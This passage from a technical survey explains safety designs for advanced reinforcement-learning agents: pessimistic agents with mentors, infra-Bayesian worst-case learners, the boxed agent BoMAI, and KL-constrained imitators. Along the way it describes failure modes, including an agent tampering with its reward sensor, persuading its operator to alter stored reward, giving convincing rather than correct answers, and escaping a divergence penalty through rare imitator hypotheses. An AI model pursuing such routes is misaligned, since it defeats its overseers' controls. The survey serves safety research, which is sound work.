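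Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk is. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10 per cent chance of death in every round and another gives none. Each round the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 rounds those odds have fallen by a factor of nearly 200. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, because the agent updates only after rounds it survives.

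An agent that expects to live forever on its present course may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as pressing a certain button, would kill it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this belief keeps the agent from pressing the button, even if the button is harmless, whereas if rewards lie between −1 and 0, the same belief leads the agent to press it.

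## Caution in unprecedented situations

Even a universal agent may press an untested button that it thinks could be fatal, because it maximises expected utility and so weighs the risk against the possible gain. Several researchers have therefore proposed changing the decision rule so that an unlikely hypothesis can be enough to stop an action.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but does not maximise expected utility. It ranks its models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$. If $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

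$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h).$$

Suppose the greenhouse agent has a pump for a new fertiliser, and nobody has ever switched the pump on. The agent has three models, which make the same predictions about everything except the pump.

| Model | Probability | Reward per round, usual routine | Reward per round, pump on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fertiliser helps | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
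| It does slight harm | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| It kills the plants | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An expected-utility maximiser values the pump at 0.845 and switches it on. With $\beta=0.8$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also switches the pump on. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers the first two models, so the pump's worst-case value is 0.5 and the agent keeps to the routine. With $\beta=0.99$, it considers all three, and the worst-case value falls to 0.

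The cut-off is sharp. At $\beta=0.95$ the agent ignores the deadly model completely, so it would switch the pump on if the routine earned only 0.4. At $\beta=0.99$ it leaves the pump off, no matter how promising the other two models are.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can choose actions for it. In each round, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever every option has a worst-case value of 0.

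Suppose the agent in the greenhouse thinks there is an even chance that the mentor would use the pump. Then, 45 per cent of the time, it draws a helpful fertiliser and a mentor who uses it. The gain is 0.3, so if the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers in 15 per cent of these cases, or about 7 per cent of all rounds. If the mentor switches the pump on, the agent finds out what the pump does.

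Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

### Respecting precedent

Their main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that does so, or $E$ never happens. Here $\mu_E$ is a variant of the true environment $\mu$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ occurs and then gives a reward of 0 for ever.

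Until $E$ occurs, the two environments make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative odds. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another action or defers. The similar environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior needed a large weight to control an expected-utility maximiser, but a small weight is enough to control a pessimist.

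The designers do not have to describe $E$, or even think of it, but the agent's class of models must contain both the true environment and the variant. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains the variant by including all models within certain limits on computing time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can recognise within related limits. The performance results also require that the agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

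For every event that a program can recognise, Solomonoff's class contains a model in which that event ruins everything. An agent whose models describe only coins has no model in which pressing a button ruins everything, so planning for its worst model gives it no reason to avoid the button. Pessimism is therefore much more useful with the universal agent's hypotheses than with the rational agent's.

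The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $\mu$ has weight $2^{-50}$ and describing $E$ takes 20 more bits, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be below about $10^{-23}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the agent starts with more weight on the true environment $\mu$. If that weight rises to one half, $1-\beta$ can be as large as about $5\times10^{-9}$.

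The guarantee also covers only the action that finally brings $E$ about, so the agent's earlier actions can still lead to a point where the mentor unknowingly causes $E$. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to play heads more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1. Let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't play the heads that brings $E$ about, so the mentor probably will.

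Pessimism might also stop an agent from tampering with its reward. If both *Display* and *Camera* are in the agent's set, it values holding a card in front of the camera at no more than *Display* predicts, so it has no reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument informally and do not claim to have settled the matter. The protection would disappear if *Display* became so improbable that it dropped out of the set.

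### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed since 2020, is meant for environments that no hypothesis of the agent describes completely. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. In the simplest case each is a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set $\kappa$ of distributions. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

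$$a^*=\arg\max_a\min_{q\in\kappa}\mathbf E_q[r(a)].$$

The Choquet valuation of semimeasures is a worst-case rule. Suppose a bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. A Bayesian who considers red and not red equally likely would pay up to 50 for the bet, while an agent using the worst-case rule would pay at most 30.

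At a price of 50, the second agent would refuse to buy or sell the bet, since it could expect to lose 20 either way. This violates Sunehag and Hutter's condition that an agent accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the reverse, so the agent is not an expected-utility maximiser in their sense. However, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the agent's rule, worst-case choice over a set of distributions, follows from a different set of natural axioms.

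In the guessing game, the earlier rule that every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it corresponds to the set of all sources that obey it, whatever their odd-numbered symbols are. The agent can earn 1 in every even round by repeating the last symbol. In odd rounds it can guess by tossing a coin, which earns 0.5 on average as long as the source's symbol does not depend on the toss. Its worst-case value is therefore 0.75 a round.

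An agent that learns the rule can secure nearly 0.75 a round even if an opponent or an uncomputable process chooses the odd symbols. If those symbols are all ones, an informed agent would earn 1 a round, but the guarantee is still only 0.75. The 2026 paper on robust bandits likewise defines regret relative to the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. The learner must discover which credal set is correct, whereas in the related theory of smoothed adversaries it knows the set from the start.

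A hypothesis can be even less complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and give a lower bound on the sum of its average reward and a score for the next state. They leave the effects of all other actions open. For example, a hypothesis might give watering a value of at least 0.7 when the soil is dry, which can be true even if the greenhouse is too complicated for the agent to model.

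Cohen and Hutter's agent differs because each of its models is complete. They prove that all the models in its set come to predict correctly along the path the agent follows, so its pessimism about familiar actions fades. The uncertainty inside a credal set need not fade, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which member is correct. The infra-Bayesian agent has a guaranteed minimum reward in a partly unknown world, but not the guarantee about precedent. It also remains vulnerable to traps. Ordinary hypotheses are credal sets with one member, so an infra-Bayesian agent can't learn which of the two sealed buttons it faces without risking the game.

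### Keeping a plan after an observation

Worst-case choice makes updating more complicated. Suppose the world is either generous or mean, and somebody is about to toss a fair coin. On tails, the agent receives 1 in the generous world and 0 in the mean one. On heads, it chooses between a guaranteed 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 in the mean world and 0 in the generous one.

Before the toss, planning to bet is worth 0.5 in both worlds, while planning to take the 0.4 is worth only 0.2 in the mean world, so the agent plans to bet. But once the coin shows heads, the bet is worth 0 in the worst case, so an agent that simply applied Bayes' rule within each world would abandon its plan and take the 0.4.

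The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping an account of what did not happen. It values a return $f$ under each distribution $\mu$ as

$$\lambda\,\mathbf E_\mu[f]+b,$$

where $\lambda$ reflects the probability of what the agent has observed and $b$ is the expected return from the branches it has ruled out. After heads, $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both worlds, and $b$ is 0.5 in the generous world and 0 in the mean one. Betting is still worth 0.5 in the worst case and the certain payment 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan.

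In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. The agent handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, such as repeated choices between slot machines. When its set contained a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

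In the most informative experiment, one machine gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first machine also had a small chance of deducting 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that maximised expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
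|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helped only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it led to high regret. Choosing the worse machine in those worlds adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times.

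In another experiment, one machine's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and the chances could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, and would have done so even if the first had kept paying more. It did better than the worst result among the Bayesian agents, but each of those had a prior that assigned all probability to one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

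### A boxed agent with short episodes

Another way to limit an agent is to change what it plans for. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, which always ends before the door opens. If the operator ends the episode early by opening the door, the remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI therefore seems to gain nothing by influencing the outside world.

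This argument has a gap, because BoMAI might hypothesise that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. It would then have a reason to persuade the operator to have the number altered. If nobody has ever altered the memory, past data cannot rule this hypothesis out, just as they could not distinguish *Display* from *Camera*.

Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior that penalises memory. A model can use unlimited memory to calculate what happens between episodes, but during an episode it has only $\ell$ cells, and its prior weight is proportional to $s^\ell$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. They assume that an accurate model in which BoMAI's reward depends on its influence outside the room needs more cells than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually and permanently stops using such models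 tends to 1 as $s$ tends to 0.

BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor take over whole episodes, more often when it expects to learn more. Its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's if its hypothesis classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy.

The safety theorem puts no limit on how long the agent may take to become safe. An agent that was dangerous for its first million episodes and harmless afterwards would satisfy it. A stronger penalty may also delay the safe period, because it applies to the true model too. If $s=1/2$, a true model that needs 1,000 cells starts 1,000 bits behind an otherwise equal model that needs none, and if $s=0.01$, it starts about 6,600 bits behind.

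Cohen and colleagues argue only informally about the early period. They expect that, well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, also makes only informal claims about this period. There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Successful programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments, which Cohen and colleagues treat as a proof of concept.

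Even a harmless BoMAI might be unhelpful, because it has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier answer.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)$ of the agent's policy $\pi$ from the imitator $\xi$. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably constrain an advanced agent if the imitator is a Bayesian with a wide class of hypotheses.

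Training teaches an imitator to give high probability to what a trusted person does, but it doesn't ensure that the imitator gives very low probability to everything the person would never do. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that takes the action one time in 1,000 can have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

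The problem is worst after an unprecedented event. For every hypothesis about the person, the imitator also has a variant in which the person behaves the same way until the event and then pursues reward almost perfectly. These variants resemble $\mu_E$, but whereas $\mu_E$ makes a pessimistic agent hold back, they make reward-seeking behaviour look like something the person might do.

If such a variant takes 30 extra bits to describe, the imitator still assigns it about $2^{-30}$ of the original hypothesis's weight when the event occurs. An agent can then pursue reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by about 30 bits in total. Pursuing reward adds few bits because a short program can search for a reward-seeking policy.

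More training data doesn't remove these variants, since they fit all of it. It only means that future unprecedented events must be more complicated, and even that helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and received a higher reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With limits on total divergence of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits), the trained agents often fell silent. Switching to silence used much of the permitted divergence, but staying silent added little more. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent of comparisons.

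This shows that an agent can steer an imitator towards a simple behaviour that people would rarely show in such a conversation. It does not confirm the whole theory. Cohen and colleagues say that silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, and that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had defined earlier. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the person gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models put the probability that the person waters the plants at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the probability that the person opens the vents at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator waters the plants with probability 0.6, opens the vents with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. If the true model of the person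 is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays close to this imitator therefore stays at least as close to the person.

### The price of caution

Every situation is new in some respect, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem about precedent does not distinguish harmful novelty from harmless. Let $E$ be "the game reaches round 1,048,576". Every action in that round brings $E$ about, so if $\mu_E$ is in the pessimistic agent's set, every option has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent calls its mentor. The next positive reward refutes $\mu_E$, so this false alarm leads to only one call. But there are up to about a million descriptions of 20 bits, and an agent cautious enough to take all of them into account could raise many false alarms.

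Raising $\beta$ protects against more complicated events but causes more false alarms. An event's simplicity is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The agent could stop at round 1,048,576 because that round is easy to describe as $2^{20}$, yet cause a leak of one particular chemical because describing the leak might take thousands of bits.

Pessimism also limits how far an agent can improve on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with $\beta=0.99$ to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain. But the earlier safety guarantee needed $1-\beta$ to be about $5\times10^{-9}$. With $\beta$ that close to 1, the agent would pass up many opportunities that a sensible person would take.

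The mentor must be safe as well as available, since it takes many of the first steps into new situations. Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly their agent's requests decline. For the pessimistic imitator, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability of $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ would satisfy this, but the imitator would then make about 2,000 requests in the first million rounds and would never stop asking entirely.

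Computation is the most immediate obstacle. The pessimistic agent, BoMAI and the pessimistic imitator all need beliefs over enormous classes of models, and nobody has a tractable version that is known to keep the guarantees. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models together might approximate the imitator's set of models, but they would not rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the trained models covered all the relevant hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues' agent runs, but only on small problems, and they have not yet extended it to decisions with several steps. AIXI Labs plans to develop and prototype safety measures based on this kind of theory.
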